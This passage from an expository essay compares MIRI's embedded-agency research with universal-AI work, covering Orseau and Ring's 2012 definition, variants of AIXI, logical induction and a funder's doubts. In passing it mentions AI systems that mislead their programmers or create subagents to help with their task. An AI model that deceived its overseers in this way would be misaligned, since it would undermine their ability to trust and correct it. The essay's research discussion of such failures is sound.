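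MIRI's own 2014 paper suggests that the claim about standpoints is too strong if it means that an embedded agent can't compare programs at all. Fallenstein and Soares applied the 2012 definition to an AGI that chooses its next version. Although this agent is inside the world, it can treat a possible successor as a candidate with an expected value, much as the outside designer treats the first program. But it can't calculate this value exactly for every candidate.

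An agent can have the 2012 equation as its goal without the designer's powers, but it still needs a way to reason about that goal. Fallenstein and Soares ran into the Löbian obstacle at this point. Their paper answers the claim that nobody inside the world can use the definition, but it also confirms that using it requires a further theory.

One part of the survey, which Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation, concerns agents that build successors more intelligent than themselves. The definition would have been more useful there, but they listed the 2012 paper only under world-models in the survey's reading list and left out the 2014 paper that had applied the definition to successors. They judged the definition as an account of belief, the purpose it suits least.

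"Embedded Agency" was more favorable to Dai's updateless decision theory than to the 2012 definition, although the two have much the same structure. The theory tells an agent to do whatever it would have committed to before making any observations. In the paper's example, Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at working out how Alice thinks, then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars.

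If Alice sees a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she gets a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. Updateless decision theory therefore recommends never showing it. The 2012 definition would select the same policy, because it scores a whole program before anyone deals the cards.

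Demski and Garrabrant raise the difficulty that the updateless theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, whereas a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along. This applies equally to Orseau and Ring, because their 2012 designer makes the only genuine choice once, at the start, and so has to have thought of everything by then. The objection to the designer can therefore be made more exact, since a designer who lived inside the world but could foresee everything would be just as unrealistic.

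### A standard without a method

The 2012 definition sets a standard of performance, so it doesn't have to explain how a program should think, just as the rules of chess define checkmate without specifying how to reach it. The claim that a theory of embedded rationality should explain reasoning from inside therefore expresses what Demski and Garrabrant wanted. They were looking for a theory of rational belief with foundations as strong as those that Bayesian reasoning gives to dualistic agents.

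Three years earlier MIRI had asked for something else. In the report that MIRI released in January 2015, Soares wanted a precise statement of the problem that an agent inside its world has to solve. He took Solomonoff and Hutter as his models, because each of them had described a problem completely enough for an ideal solution to follow. Soares listed what such a description needs, and his list makes it possible to compare the 2012 definition with Legg's measure:

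| What the description needs | Legg's measure | The 2012 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A set of possible environments | Computable environments that exchange actions and percepts with the agent | Worlds that can store and run a starting program of limited length |
| A way to score the agent | Total reward | Weighted utility of everything that happens to the agent's bits, with the utility function left open |
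| Weights for the environments | More weight for shorter descriptions | A universal distribution, adjusted for what people already know |

Soares wrote that it is hard to say formally what it means for an environment to "embed" an algorithm. Orseau and Ring had a simple answer, at least for the first step, which was that somebody writes the bits into the world's memory and the world runs them. Soares didn't take this up. He mentioned their paper only in a footnote, where he wrote that people have to supply a distribution $\rho$ that already describes their beliefs about the environment, so he thought the definition "sheds little light" on how an agent could learn about the world that contains it.

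The footnote is only partly fair, because Solomonoff and Hutter also begin with a distribution over environments. Orseau and Ring preferred a universal distribution like Solomonoff and Hutter's because people can't be certain what the true environment is. They would also have accepted an accurate model of the real world, but thought this was arguably unrealistic.

The important difference from AIXI is that in the 2012 definition, the people who evaluate the agent use the distribution, rather than the agent itself. AIXI revises its distribution after every percept, so Hutter's theory includes an account of learning. The agent in the 2012 definition has whatever beliefs its program happens to produce, and Soares was right that the definition gives no rule for forming them.

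The 2012 definition is therefore closer to what MIRI asked for in 2015 than to what it asked for in 2018. The argument about the outside designer is sound, but it shows only that the definition doesn't explain how an agent can reason from inside its environment, and Orseau and Ring never claimed it did.

A standard can still help people find a method. Anyone who proposes a rule for reasoning from inside an environment can write it into a starting program and calculate its score in a small world. The agent that searches for proofs and ends up with $5 would fail this test.

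### Too few assumptions

Wyeth and Hutter rejected the definition for a different reason. They thought it seemed to capture all the problems of being embedded, but it "makes so few assumptions" that they weren't convinced of its value as a theory of intelligence. They gave no further argument in their 2025 paper, but one is easy to construct.

The utility function can depend on the whole history of the agent's bits, including its starting program. So for any program, even one that does nothing, we can define a utility function that is 1 at every step if the agent started as that program and 0 otherwise. That program is then optimal. Without limits on the utility function, every program therefore counts as the most intelligent one for some choice of utility.

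Orseau and Ring could reply that people would supply their real goals and their real knowledge of the world. But then those goals and that knowledge do nearly all the work, and the theory has little to add. Legg's measure leaves less open, because reward is the only goal and the weights depend only on the choice of universal machine. (The dogmatic prior is a reminder that this choice can also do a lot of damage.)

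The positive results in universal AI depend on restrictions of this kind. Solomonoff's error bound requires data from a computable source, and the convergence results for reflective oracles require a world that a program with access to the oracle can compute. The 2012 paper contains no comparable assumption from which to derive a positive result.

Adding assumptions would resolve this complaint but not MIRI's. The two-bit example fully specifies the world and the utility function without showing how an agent should reason.

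Wyeth and Hutter preferred the reflective version of AIXI, which MIRI had developed. They named one serious limitation. The agent has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat the prospect of repeatedly improving itself. The 2012 definition, which they found too thin, can at least represent repeated self-improvement, because each improved version is a later state of the world.

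### Ideals that nobody can run

Demski and Garrabrant accept that a model can be useful even if nobody can run it. They anticipated that their criticism of AIXI could be mistaken for a complaint about this, so they described an argument between a theorist and a programmer. The programmer complains that the theorist's model would take far too long to run. The theorist replies that nobody is supposed to run it, and that its purpose is to explain something that also matters for programs people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist and say that the answers to their own puzzles don't need to be runnable either.

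"Embedded Agency" objects that AIXI has to be much bigger than its world. The paper accepts impractical models in general, but points out that what makes a model impractical can also make it too unlike the thing it is meant to explain. AIXI succeeds by considering every possible world in full detail, and an agent inside a world has to manage without doing that.

A smaller version of AIXI has the same problem, as Soares showed for predictors that consider only short, fast programs. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 hypotheses and runs each of them for a million steps per turn. The predictor needs a billion steps per turn, and computing any world that contains it takes at least as many. None of its hypotheses runs for more than a million steps per turn, so it assigns probability zero to every world in which it exists.

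"Bigger" refers to computing power, not the length of a description. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that an agent could know the laws of physics and the initial state of its universe and still be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

MIRI had little objection to incomputable ideals. Soares expected the answers to his questions to be "almost certainly uncomputable" but thought they would still be useful for judging practical programs. MIRI's reflective oracles are incomputable too. Leike and Hutter, on the universal-AI side, were more worried that an ideal nobody could even approximate would be useless. So a disagreement over computability alone can't explain why MIRI left the 2012 definition aside.

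The complaint about size also does not apply to the agent in this definition, because only the designer needs unlimited computing power. Orseau and Ring could defend this designer as Demski and Garrabrant defend their own ideals, by saying that nobody needs to run it. "Embedded Agency" does not directly answer this defence. Demski and Garrabrant would probably reply that a designer who foresees everything is too unlike an embedded agent to show how one thinks. That is a reasonable reply if the aim is to understand thinking, but a weaker one if the aim is to say which programs are good.

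Two days after MIRI published this part of the survey, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist went further, arguing in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* that a proper treatment of embeddedness would make theories like AIXI irrelevant or useless. By analogy, one could define ideal chess as consulting every possible player and weighting their moves by their past results. A strong player may choose similar moves, but she isn't following that rule even approximately, because she has only her own strategy.

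The same argument would count against a designer who searches through all programs. Demski and Garrabrant don't go this far. They think AIXI describes one part of what a realistic agent does, which is roughly Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses. But they think an embedded agent's other problems are different in kind, and that a better approximation of AIXI wouldn't solve them.

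Some of this criticism has since persuaded Wyeth, who calls himself an AIXI enthusiast. He no longer believes that the theory can deal directly with limits on computation. He had tried to imagine an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, and concluded that there wasn't much of interest to say about it. AIXI never needs a calculator or scratch paper, so it is no guide to when a limited agent should use them. He gives Demski nearly all the credit for convincing him.

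Wyeth also thinks that MIRI set "a very high bar". A complete theory of agents with limited computing power would have to be something like the best program for a given physical machine, and even an approximate solution would seem to solve AI in practice. In 2012, Orseau and Ring had defined the best program for a given place in the world. Their framework also covers calculators and scratch paper, because they are parts of the environment that the program can use.

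The remaining dispute is whether an ideal of embedded agency may ignore the fact that the agent is small. Wyeth chose to study how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act, on the grounds that some problems of embedded agency have little to do with computing power. For example, an environment can corrupt an agent's code no matter how fast the agent thinks.

He concedes that this could turn out to be a "theory of nothing", since any agent inside a world with limited computation must be limited too. One could let the agent and the world both grow without bound, but the result might depend on which grows faster. Demski and Garrabrant's definition of "embedded" requires the agent to be smaller than its environment, so Wyeth's agent isn't embedded in their sense.

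## Which claims about AIXI's failure as an embedded agent have been proved

The best-known objection to AIXI as an agent inside the world is Yudkowsky's prediction, made in a blog comment, that it would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". He gave no proof. His reason, according to the Alignment Forum's reference entry *Anvil Problem*, was that AIXI can't conceive of an outside event that changes how it computes. This objection has little to do with computing power.

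AIXI's equation excludes futures in which a damaged AIXI picks a bad action, but it doesn't follow that AIXI will drop an anvil on itself. It will do so only if it expects at least as much reward from dropping the anvil as from leaving it alone, which depends on the percepts its hypotheses predict.

### What AIXI can foresee

Rob Bensinger developed the objection in a series of LessWrong posts on naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a physical world that contains its own hardware. One post, *The Problem with AIXI* (March 2014), is a dialogue that discusses a remedy Hutter had suggested, in which a human rewards AIXI for doing the right thing and lowers the reward as it starts to lift the anvil. AIXI can learn from this to leave anvils alone, but the dialogue argues that it will still be certain that damage to its body can never corrupt its memories.

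In his 2013 interview with MIRI, Orseau rejected the simplest version of the anvil story, because even a traditional agent can foresee the loss of its sensors. He was closer to Bensinger on memory, and warned that a collision might give a robot amnesia.

Readers of *The Problem with AIXI* made similar distinctions. One imagined a single AIXI running on several machines in different places. If somebody destroys one machine, the agent stops receiving data from that place and can no longer act there, and it can learn this like any other regularity. Another remarked that their own children would have died of this kind of mistake without supervision. Bensinger replied that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one. He also quoted AIXI researchers who had seen a draft, one of whom found the dialogue far more thoughtful than the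 average criticism of AIXI.

AIXI does have something close to a conception of death. Some programs on its list stop printing percepts at some point, and researchers often treat this as the end of the agent's life. Bensinger objected that such a program describes the end of everything rather than a world that carries on without AIXI. For an agent that values only reward the two amount to the same thing, since neither pays anything. (This assumes the recursive definition of value, not the one that conditions on surviving for ever.)

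AIXI can't observe its own death and then learn from it. If the instruction to stop when the anvil lands adds 20 bits to a program, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. Both fit everything AIXI has seen so far, so it would need indirect evidence to favor the longer one, such as the loss of one of its machines. Nobody has proved that it would or wouldn't get this evidence in time.

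### Learning from harmless damage

Wyeth discusses a milder kind of damage in which the agent survives but doesn't do what it chose to do. He credits Samuel Alexander with the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for staying outside a contaminated room. If the robot goes in, it earns 1 for cleaning and 0 for spilling the waste. Radiation in the room turns "clean" into "spill" half the time. AIXI's record contains the actions the robot carried out, rather than the ones AIXI chose, so in that record cleaning has always earned 1 and spilling 0. AIXI therefore goes back in, planning to clean, and earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 it would have earned outside.

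Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant for this situation, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step it computes from its percepts alone what it would have chosen in each earlier cycle, and uses those choices in place of the recorded actions. In the example, it concludes that it chose to clean every time and that half of these choices earned no reward, so it values going in at 0.5 and stays outside.

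Hardened AIXI handles any computable corruption. It receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an undamaged AIXI would in a game whose rules include the corruption. If the damage swapped two of the robot's controls, hardened AIXI would learn to use each in place of the other.

The step from radiation to anvils is informal. Engineers would tamper with the agent harmlessly, and the agent would notice that physical events can interfere with its choices. It should then expect that crushing its computer would interfere with them permanently. This may work in practice, but it relies on engineers tampering with the agent before it gets near an anvil. The method also assumes that the agent can recalculate its old choices exactly, but a real program only approximates AIXI. If the program received more computing power, it would disagree with its earlier choices and might mistake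 its earlier limitations for outside interference.

### Joint AIXI

Hardened AIXI still treats its choices as coming from outside the world. A more direct way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions along with everything else. Many people assumed this would fail, but Wyeth couldn't find a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, so Wyeth and Hutter investigated the question in their 2025 paper.

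They studied joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's universal distribution $M$ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as if a single program had printed all of it. After an action, joint AIXI predicts the next percept by ordinary conditional probability:

$$M(e_t \mid a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}\,a_t) \;=\; \frac{M(a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}\,a_te_t)}{M(a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}\,a_t)}$$

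Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole series of percepts, here called $J$:

$$J(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \prod_{i=1}^{t} M(e_i \mid a_1e_1\ldots a_{i-1}e_{i-1}\,a_i)$$

Joint AIXI plans as AIXI does but uses $J$ in place of $\xi$, AIXI's mixture of environments. The double bar separates percepts from the actions they respond to.

The change makes the agent treat its own actions as evidence about its environment. Suppose joint AIXI considers two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and every action earns a reward of 1. Under the second, it goes left with probability 0.1 and every action earns 0. Going left has no effect on the reward, so AIXI would expect 0.5 from either direction. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from going left and 0.1 from going right, because going left is evidence for the first hypothesis. This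 is evidential decision theory, though Wyeth and Hutter call it somewhat short-sighted because its predictions don't account for the actions the agent intends to take later.

Joint AIXI can't rely on Solomonoff's guarantee for computable sources, because its own choices are incomputable. The percepts may still follow a simple rule. Wyeth and Hutter tested whether $M$ would learn that rule regardless of where the actions come from, using the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

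### The environment that returns the action

In the simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same bit back as its reward. If it outputs 1, 0, 0, 1, the joint sequence of actions and rewards is 11000011.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, had already studied sequences like this one, in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. Their motivation was machine learning, where a program that reads handwriting receives an image and then its label, and the labels may follow a simple rule even if the images don't. Hutter had raised the general question earlier, and experts had failed to answer it for six years.

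The answer for $M$ was negative. Because some programs stop printing, $M$ always gives some probability to the end of the sequence, and an adversary can exploit this with the following recipe:

1. Choose a number $n$ and start with an empty string.
2. Compute better and better lower estimates of the weight that $M$ gives to each one-bit extension of the string.
3. Whenever the estimate for one extension exceeds $2^{-n}$, add the opposite bit to the string and return to step 2.

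Each added bit gives up more than $2^{-n}$ of weight. The total weight is 1, so the string stops growing after fewer than $2^n$ bits, and the recipe then searches forever without adding another. Then the two possible extensions together weigh at most $2^{1-n}$. The string weighs much more, because a short program that contains $n$ and follows the recipe prints it. For $n = 32$, about 10 bits are enough to specify $n$, so the string weighs roughly $2^{-10}$ and its extensions at most $2^{-31}$. Apart from a constant factor, the odds under $M$ that any further bit will come are about one in two million. These odds are reasonable because the program that best explains the string has in fact printed its last bit.

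But the adversary joins strings of this kind, each harder for $M$ to predict than the last, into an infinite sequence. $M$ keeps assigning a high probability to the sequence ending. Lattimore and colleagues then doubled every bit, so that the odd bits can serve as actions and the even bits as the rewards that copy them. They proved that, infinitely often, the probability $M$ assigns to the copied bit is below 1 by at least some fixed amount.

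Although each prediction stays above a positive constant, their product does not. If the prediction is 0.9 at every lapse and 1 in between, $J$ is below 0.001 after 66 lapses and keeps falling towards zero.

AIXI's own mixture avoids this problem because one of its hypotheses is the program that returns whatever bit it receives. This program predicts every reward correctly for any series of actions. If it is 10 bits long, its weight is $2^{-10} = 1/1024$, so $\xi$ never falls below 1/1024 on this environment, and AIXI's total surprise is at most 10 bits, however long it runs. Joint AIXI loses about 0.15 bits at each lapse, and its total loss grows without limit.

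Joint AIXI has a similar hypothesis, for instance a program that tosses a coin for each action and copies the result. It also predicts every reward correctly, but it assigns each action a probability of only 1/2, so the probability it gives to the whole history halves every cycle. A program that happens to print the same actions and then stops can overtake it. In effect, the agent penalises a hypothesis that predicts the environment perfectly because it fails to predict the agent's own actions.

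In an aside, Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that avoids this penalty. It uses the same hypotheses about the whole sequence but updates their weights based only on how well they predicted the percepts. It always assigns at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\xi$ assigns, and at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $J$ assigns. They call it "rather fascinating" but don't analyse an agent that uses it.

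They also conjecture that $J$ sometimes does better than $\xi$ by an unlimited factor, because an agent's actions can carry information about its environment. This fits a later result in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that agents that predict themselves and their surroundings together predict more accurately on average when other agents resemble them.

### Deterministic environments

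A small repair makes $M$ learn the copied bits after all. Solomonoff proposed to rescale its predictions so that they add up to 1, where $x$ is the sequence so far and $b$ is the next bit:

$$\hat M(b \mid x) \;=\; \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

Suppose $M$ assigns 0.3 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.699 to the end of the sequence. The rescaled prediction for the correct bit is 0.3/0.301, or about 0.997.

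Lattimore and colleagues proved that this works for any rule that a program can compute. If the program always finishes, sometimes makes a prediction and is never wrong when it does, then $\hat M$'s predictions for those bits converge to certainty, even if all the other bits are arbitrary. They called the result unanticipated, because other theorems about Solomonoff's method don't depend on rescaling.

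The proof concerns programs that output the wrong next bit. Because the rule is computable, it is possible to detect the first bit at which a program breaks it and cut the output there. This turns a program that might print forever into one that prints a single finite string. Four logicians had recently proved, in then-unpublished work, that programs printing a single finite string make up a vanishing share of $M$'s weight along any infinite sequence, so the wrong bit's share vanishes too.

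Wyeth and Hutter applied this to agents. In any computable deterministic environment that never stops sending percepts, joint AIXI's rescaled predictions converge to the truth for every possible series of actions, even if an adversary chooses them all.

The theorem doesn't cover environments with any randomness. Nobody knows whether $\hat M$ would learn the probability 0.9 if the environment returned the agent's bit only nine times out of ten. Lattimore and colleagues left this case open, and Wyeth and Hutter think a positive answer unlikely. There is also no bound on how long the learning takes, whereas Solomonoff's original theorem limits the total error.

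An agent can predict accurately and still get stuck repeating poor actions, as it can with a dogmatic prior. For example, an agent that always outputs 0 in the copying environment soon predicts its reward of 0 perfectly.

### Would joint AIXI ever choose those actions?

Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce the adversary's sequence, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, and this greatly limits their negative result. The sequence has to be incomputable, since $M$ learns every computable one. But in the copying environment, an agent that wants reward has every reason to output 1 each time. The joint sequence would then be an endless string of 1s, which a very short program can print, so joint AIXI's predictions would soon be almost perfect. The theorem proves that a guarantee is missing, without showing that the agent does anything foolish.

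The lapses could in principle affect a decision. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.5, and an agent wrongly assigns probability 0.7 to the sequence ending if it presses the first. It then values the first button at 0.3 and presses the second. No proof rules this out for joint AIXI, but nobody has described an environment in which it happens.

These theorems don't cover the anvil problem. They concern whether an agent predicts its percepts correctly, and nothing in the copying environment can damage the agent. Yudkowsky's prediction is about plain AIXI, which doesn't predict its own actions, and it remains unproved.

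MIRI's researchers had already acted on the assumption that joint AIXI fails. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this presumed failure motivated reflective AIXI. The 2011 theorems, which Hutter co-wrote, were four years old by then, but nobody had connected them to the dispute. Wyeth's series *AIXI Agent foundations* aims to make the informal complaints about AIXI rigorous. He calls the new results easy corollaries of the 2011 paper, and after proving them he concluded that MIRI "had a point about this one".

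### An agent that has to trust itself

In July 2025 Wyeth combined joint prediction with MIRI's oracle in *Unbounded Embedded Agency: AEDT w.r.t. rOSI*. The abbreviations stand for action evidential decision theory and reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction. He calls the agent self-reflective AIXI. It has a single distribution $R$ over actions and percepts, and after a history $h$ it chooses

$$\pi(h) \in \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\,\sum_i \gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; h a \Bigr]$$

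where $\gamma_i$ is the weight of the reward at step $i$. The agent plans only its present action and predicts the later ones, much as Self-AIXI does.

Wyeth claims that this removes joint AIXI's problem with learning. As with reflective AIXI, the agent's hypotheses include the true environment whenever a program with access to the oracle can compute it, so the usual convergence theorems apply.

Self-reflective AIXI also copes with most corrupted actions without a special fix. In the contaminated room, it learns that "clean" comes out as "spill" half the time, because it predicts its own actions instead of assuming them. Wyeth argues that the agent becomes nearly optimal in the long run if a program with access to the oracle can compute the corruption and every action always has some small chance of occurring. It handles swapped controls less well than hardened AIXI, because it selects "left"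 when it wants the left arm to move, even if "left" always comes out as "right". Wyeth thinks this is acceptable because a decision theory should say which action the agent wants to see happen.

It makes little difference whether such an agent keeps one distribution over everything or separate ones for itself and its environment. With a reflective oracle, each approach gives any outcome at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The agent can therefore learn whether it is part of the world, even if it starts with the wrong assumption.

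An agent that predicts its own actions can do worse than one that plans them, which Wyeth illustrates with an example from a forum writer called Diffractor. An agent stands on an island and would prefer to be on the next one. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and swim, and values the plan at 1. An agent that gives itself only a 0.4 chance of swimming values the jump at 0.4, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum.

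The technical condition in Self-AIXI's convergence proof excludes such cases, but Wyeth objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion. He proposed to replace it with self-trust. Let $\psi$ be the true environment, which he took to be deterministic, and let $\psi^{\pi}$ be the distribution over histories that results when the agent really follows its policy $\pi$ there. The agent trusts itself to degree $1-\delta$ if

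$$R(h) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi}(h) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

Wyeth's theorem was that for any margin $\varepsilon$, a small enough $\delta$ brings the agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. An agent would then only need to be fairly sure that it will keep choosing the same way, and wouldn't have to assume that its choices are optimal.

Wyeth later added a note to the post saying that this theorem "is currently broken". The proof fails because the agent can undervalue actions that it would never take. In the islands example, suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the environment is as it seems and that it will follow its own policy, which is to stay. It gives the other 0.1 per cent to a hypothesis on which it jumps and sinks. To value the jump, the agent works out what would follow if it jumped. Jumping is incompatible with the first hypothesis, so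 only the second is left, and it predicts drowning. The agent therefore stays, as it expected to, and gets 0.5 when it could have had 1. Making the agent more certain that it will stay doesn't help, because the value of the jump would still depend only on the second hypothesis.

Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the proof, but he doesn't think the theorem is true as he stated it.

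## What each group counted as a useful result

The universal-AI researchers and MIRI differed more in what they wanted from mathematics than in whether they did it. Wyeth did try to prove or refute complaints about AIXI that MIRI's researchers had left informal for years. But MIRI proved many theorems, and Orseau and Ring's 2012 paper, which belongs to the universal-AI work, has a definition and hardly any results.

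### Building a general intelligence, or understanding one

Orseau and Ring wanted to build a general intelligence, and they believed that nobody could do so without "a formal, sound and practical theory of artificial intelligence". They didn't consider the work of Solomonoff, Hutter and Legg practical because it ignored real-world constraints, above all the limits on computation. They put the agent inside its environment to correct this. They also hoped that the new equation would show what people still need to learn about the universe to solve the equation. For someone with this aim, a good definition is progress in itself because it specifies what engineers should look for.

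Orseau judged AIXI in much the same way. He told MIRI in 2013 that approximating it was a plausible route to real-world AGI, although efficient approximations would probably need several new ideas. He thought the equation mattered even without such approximations because it combines planning, exploration, memory, generalisation and much else in one simple expression. He said that nobody could seriously hope to tackle AGI without understanding what a "tour de force" AIXI is.

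Soares thought much less of this synthesis. In an online discussion in 2017, he wrote that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combines ideas the field was already using, such as a penalty for complex hypotheses and a search through possible futures. He thought combining them added little for people who already knew the parts. His examples of useful basic theory were the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Two years earlier he had taken Hutter as a model of how to state a problem completely, so he seems to have valued AIXI more as a problem statement than as a source of new ideas.

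At the end of their survey, Demski and Garrabrant wrote that it covers largely the same problems as MIRI's earlier research agenda. The agenda had listed these as things that would be valuable to understand in order to make AI safe, but the survey treats them as parts of "a central mystery about how the universe works". They worried that AI developers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, since these concepts don't carry over to an agent inside its world, and they thought it unlikely that researchers would correct them just by building more capable systems. They did not expect poor counterfactual reasoning to make a future AI cause a disaster.

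Demski and Garrabrant compared their work to science and more applied safety research to engineering. They started from whatever confused them and worked forwards, rather than working backwards from what a system has to do, as an engineer would. Their ultimate aim was for future developers to understand the systems they build well enough not to depend on trial and error. But they thought it helped to be guided by curiosity, because a researcher who only asks what will help with safety is more tempted to accept shaky premises for the sake of reaching a conclusion.

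By this comparison, Orseau and Ring were closer to engineering, because they started from the machine they wanted and worked backwards to an equation for it, even though nobody could run that equation.

### A puzzle as a result

If the aim is to find where the usual concepts fail, a clear demonstration of a failure counts as a result. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of testing a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Nobody can understand its code, so the only way to gain trust in it is to run it and watch what it prints.

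Some programs print 1 for a very long time before they print their first 0. Let $BB(L)$ be the longest such delay among programs of $L$ bits that ever print a 0. Observers who want to be certain that an unknown program of this length will never print a 0 have to see $BB(L)$ ones in a row. $BB$ is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, so no computable rule for how long to test is enough for every length.

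Using the average delay doesn't help much. There are $2^L$ programs of $L$ bits, so even if all but the slowest print their 0 immediately, the average is about $BB(L)/2^L$, which still outgrows every computable function.

The argument rules out certainty from testing alone, but it is weak evidence about any particular system. A single extreme program can account for the whole average, so the average is a poor guide to a typical program. Developers also don't pick programs at random, and they can sometimes inspect what they have built. The argument would give an engineer little help in improving a design, but it is useful to someone who wants to know what kinds of trust are possible.

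MIRI announced the procrastination paradox and the Löbian obstacle as the main findings of its 2014 paper on self-improving agents. Both are ways for such an agent to fail. Orseau preferred designs with a proved guarantee, and in this paper he would have found only partial remedies for these failures.

The groups differ only in degree, though. Orseau and Ring's delusion box and forged memories are puzzles too, and they supported many of their claims with informal arguments. The groups also shared many problems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the unrealistic separation of agent and world among the problems on MIRI's agenda. It cites Orseau alongside Soares and Fallenstein on the danger that an AI might create subagents to help with its task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes agent foundations as an attempt to bridge the gap between idealised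 agents such as AIXI and real ones. That description also fits what Orseau and Ring attempted in 2012.

### Logical induction

MIRI's work on logical induction shows most clearly that its researchers did more than collect puzzles. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it hasn't had time to settle. Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such claims. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, an implication is true whenever its conclusion is true, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

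Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this requirement with one based on a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. A trader is any strategy that a program can calculate reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

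For example, suppose no fast program can predict the digits of π better than chance, and the reasoner sells shares in "the $n$th digit is a 7" for 5 cents each, for each successive $n$. About one share in ten pays a dollar, so a trader who keeps buying makes an average profit of 5 cents per share, with no limit on the total. The reasoner's prices must therefore approach 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this condition. It combines more and more traders into one, with a cap on what each may lose, and each day finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. They also proved that the condition implies many desirable properties. A logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit. The inductor also learns what it believes without the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.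 The Löbian obstacle prevents agents that rely on proofs from having a similar kind of trust.

"Logical Induction" is also close to universal AI. MIRI wanted a reasoner that, given enough time, would do as well as Solomonoff's universal distribution, and the paper proves that logical inductors do strictly better in the limit. MIRI also required the method to be computable, a stricter standard than Hutter's on this problem. This excluded a 2013 proposal by Hutter and colleagues, because Sawin and Demski had shown that no program can even approximate it.

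Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it had been unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution. Earlier researchers had therefore listed properties that a good reasoner should have, a practice that goes back at least to 1950. Here, a list of puzzles led to a single criterion with many consequences, which is similar to what Orseau admired in AIXI. But Garrabrant and colleagues described their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes resources, can take extremely long to reach good beliefs, and has no method for choosing what to reason about.

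### A funder's doubts

In 2017 the head of Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety published his doubts about this kind of research, which MIRI called highly reliable agent design. He understood its aim as a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and decide, perhaps an expanded version of AIXI. He and others had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for it, but their attempts didn't seem to capture MIRI's views. He fell back on a simple argument:

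- Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced AI could be catastrophic.
- People who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will probably make many of them.
- Basic science has a very good record of uncovering important truths that nobody could have predicted.

He still thought that the research would probably not help. Even if it reached maturity and there were little other research on AI safety, he gave it a chance of about 20 per cent of significantly helping people build the first advanced AI systems safely. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he had more hope for training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system, and AIXI and Solomonoff's method were his strongest examples of theories that hadn't. (Two accomplished machine-learning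 researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration.)

He also counted it against MIRI that few AI researchers supported the work. This is weaker evidence than it looks, as he partly recognised. He thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy, and blamed social reasons and poor communication for the fact that few professional philosophers had taken it up. He didn't explain the AI researchers' lack of interest the same way, because he knew his technical advisers well and trusted them to judge the work on its merits. He still wanted somebody to fund a moderate amount of it, partly because few others would.

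Soares replied with an example from the history of programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice seemed minor, but it still causes security holes. He thought a better theory of agency would help AI designers avoid similar mistakes. He did not expect anyone to prove an AI safe, and he thought a serious flaw would most likely just keep the system from working.

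Soares then said that MIRI foresaw many kinds of failure, such as a system that misleads its programmers, but rarely matched one research problem to one failure. He expected a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for instance, to help with many of them at once. That is plausible, but it makes the research hard to evaluate, because no single failure in a real system would show that the work had been needed.

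Most of this criticism applies at least as strongly to Orseau and Ring's definition. It is also a complete formal description with no known method for applying it to a real system, so an outsider with these doubts would have had little reason to prefer either group.

### Theory without experiments

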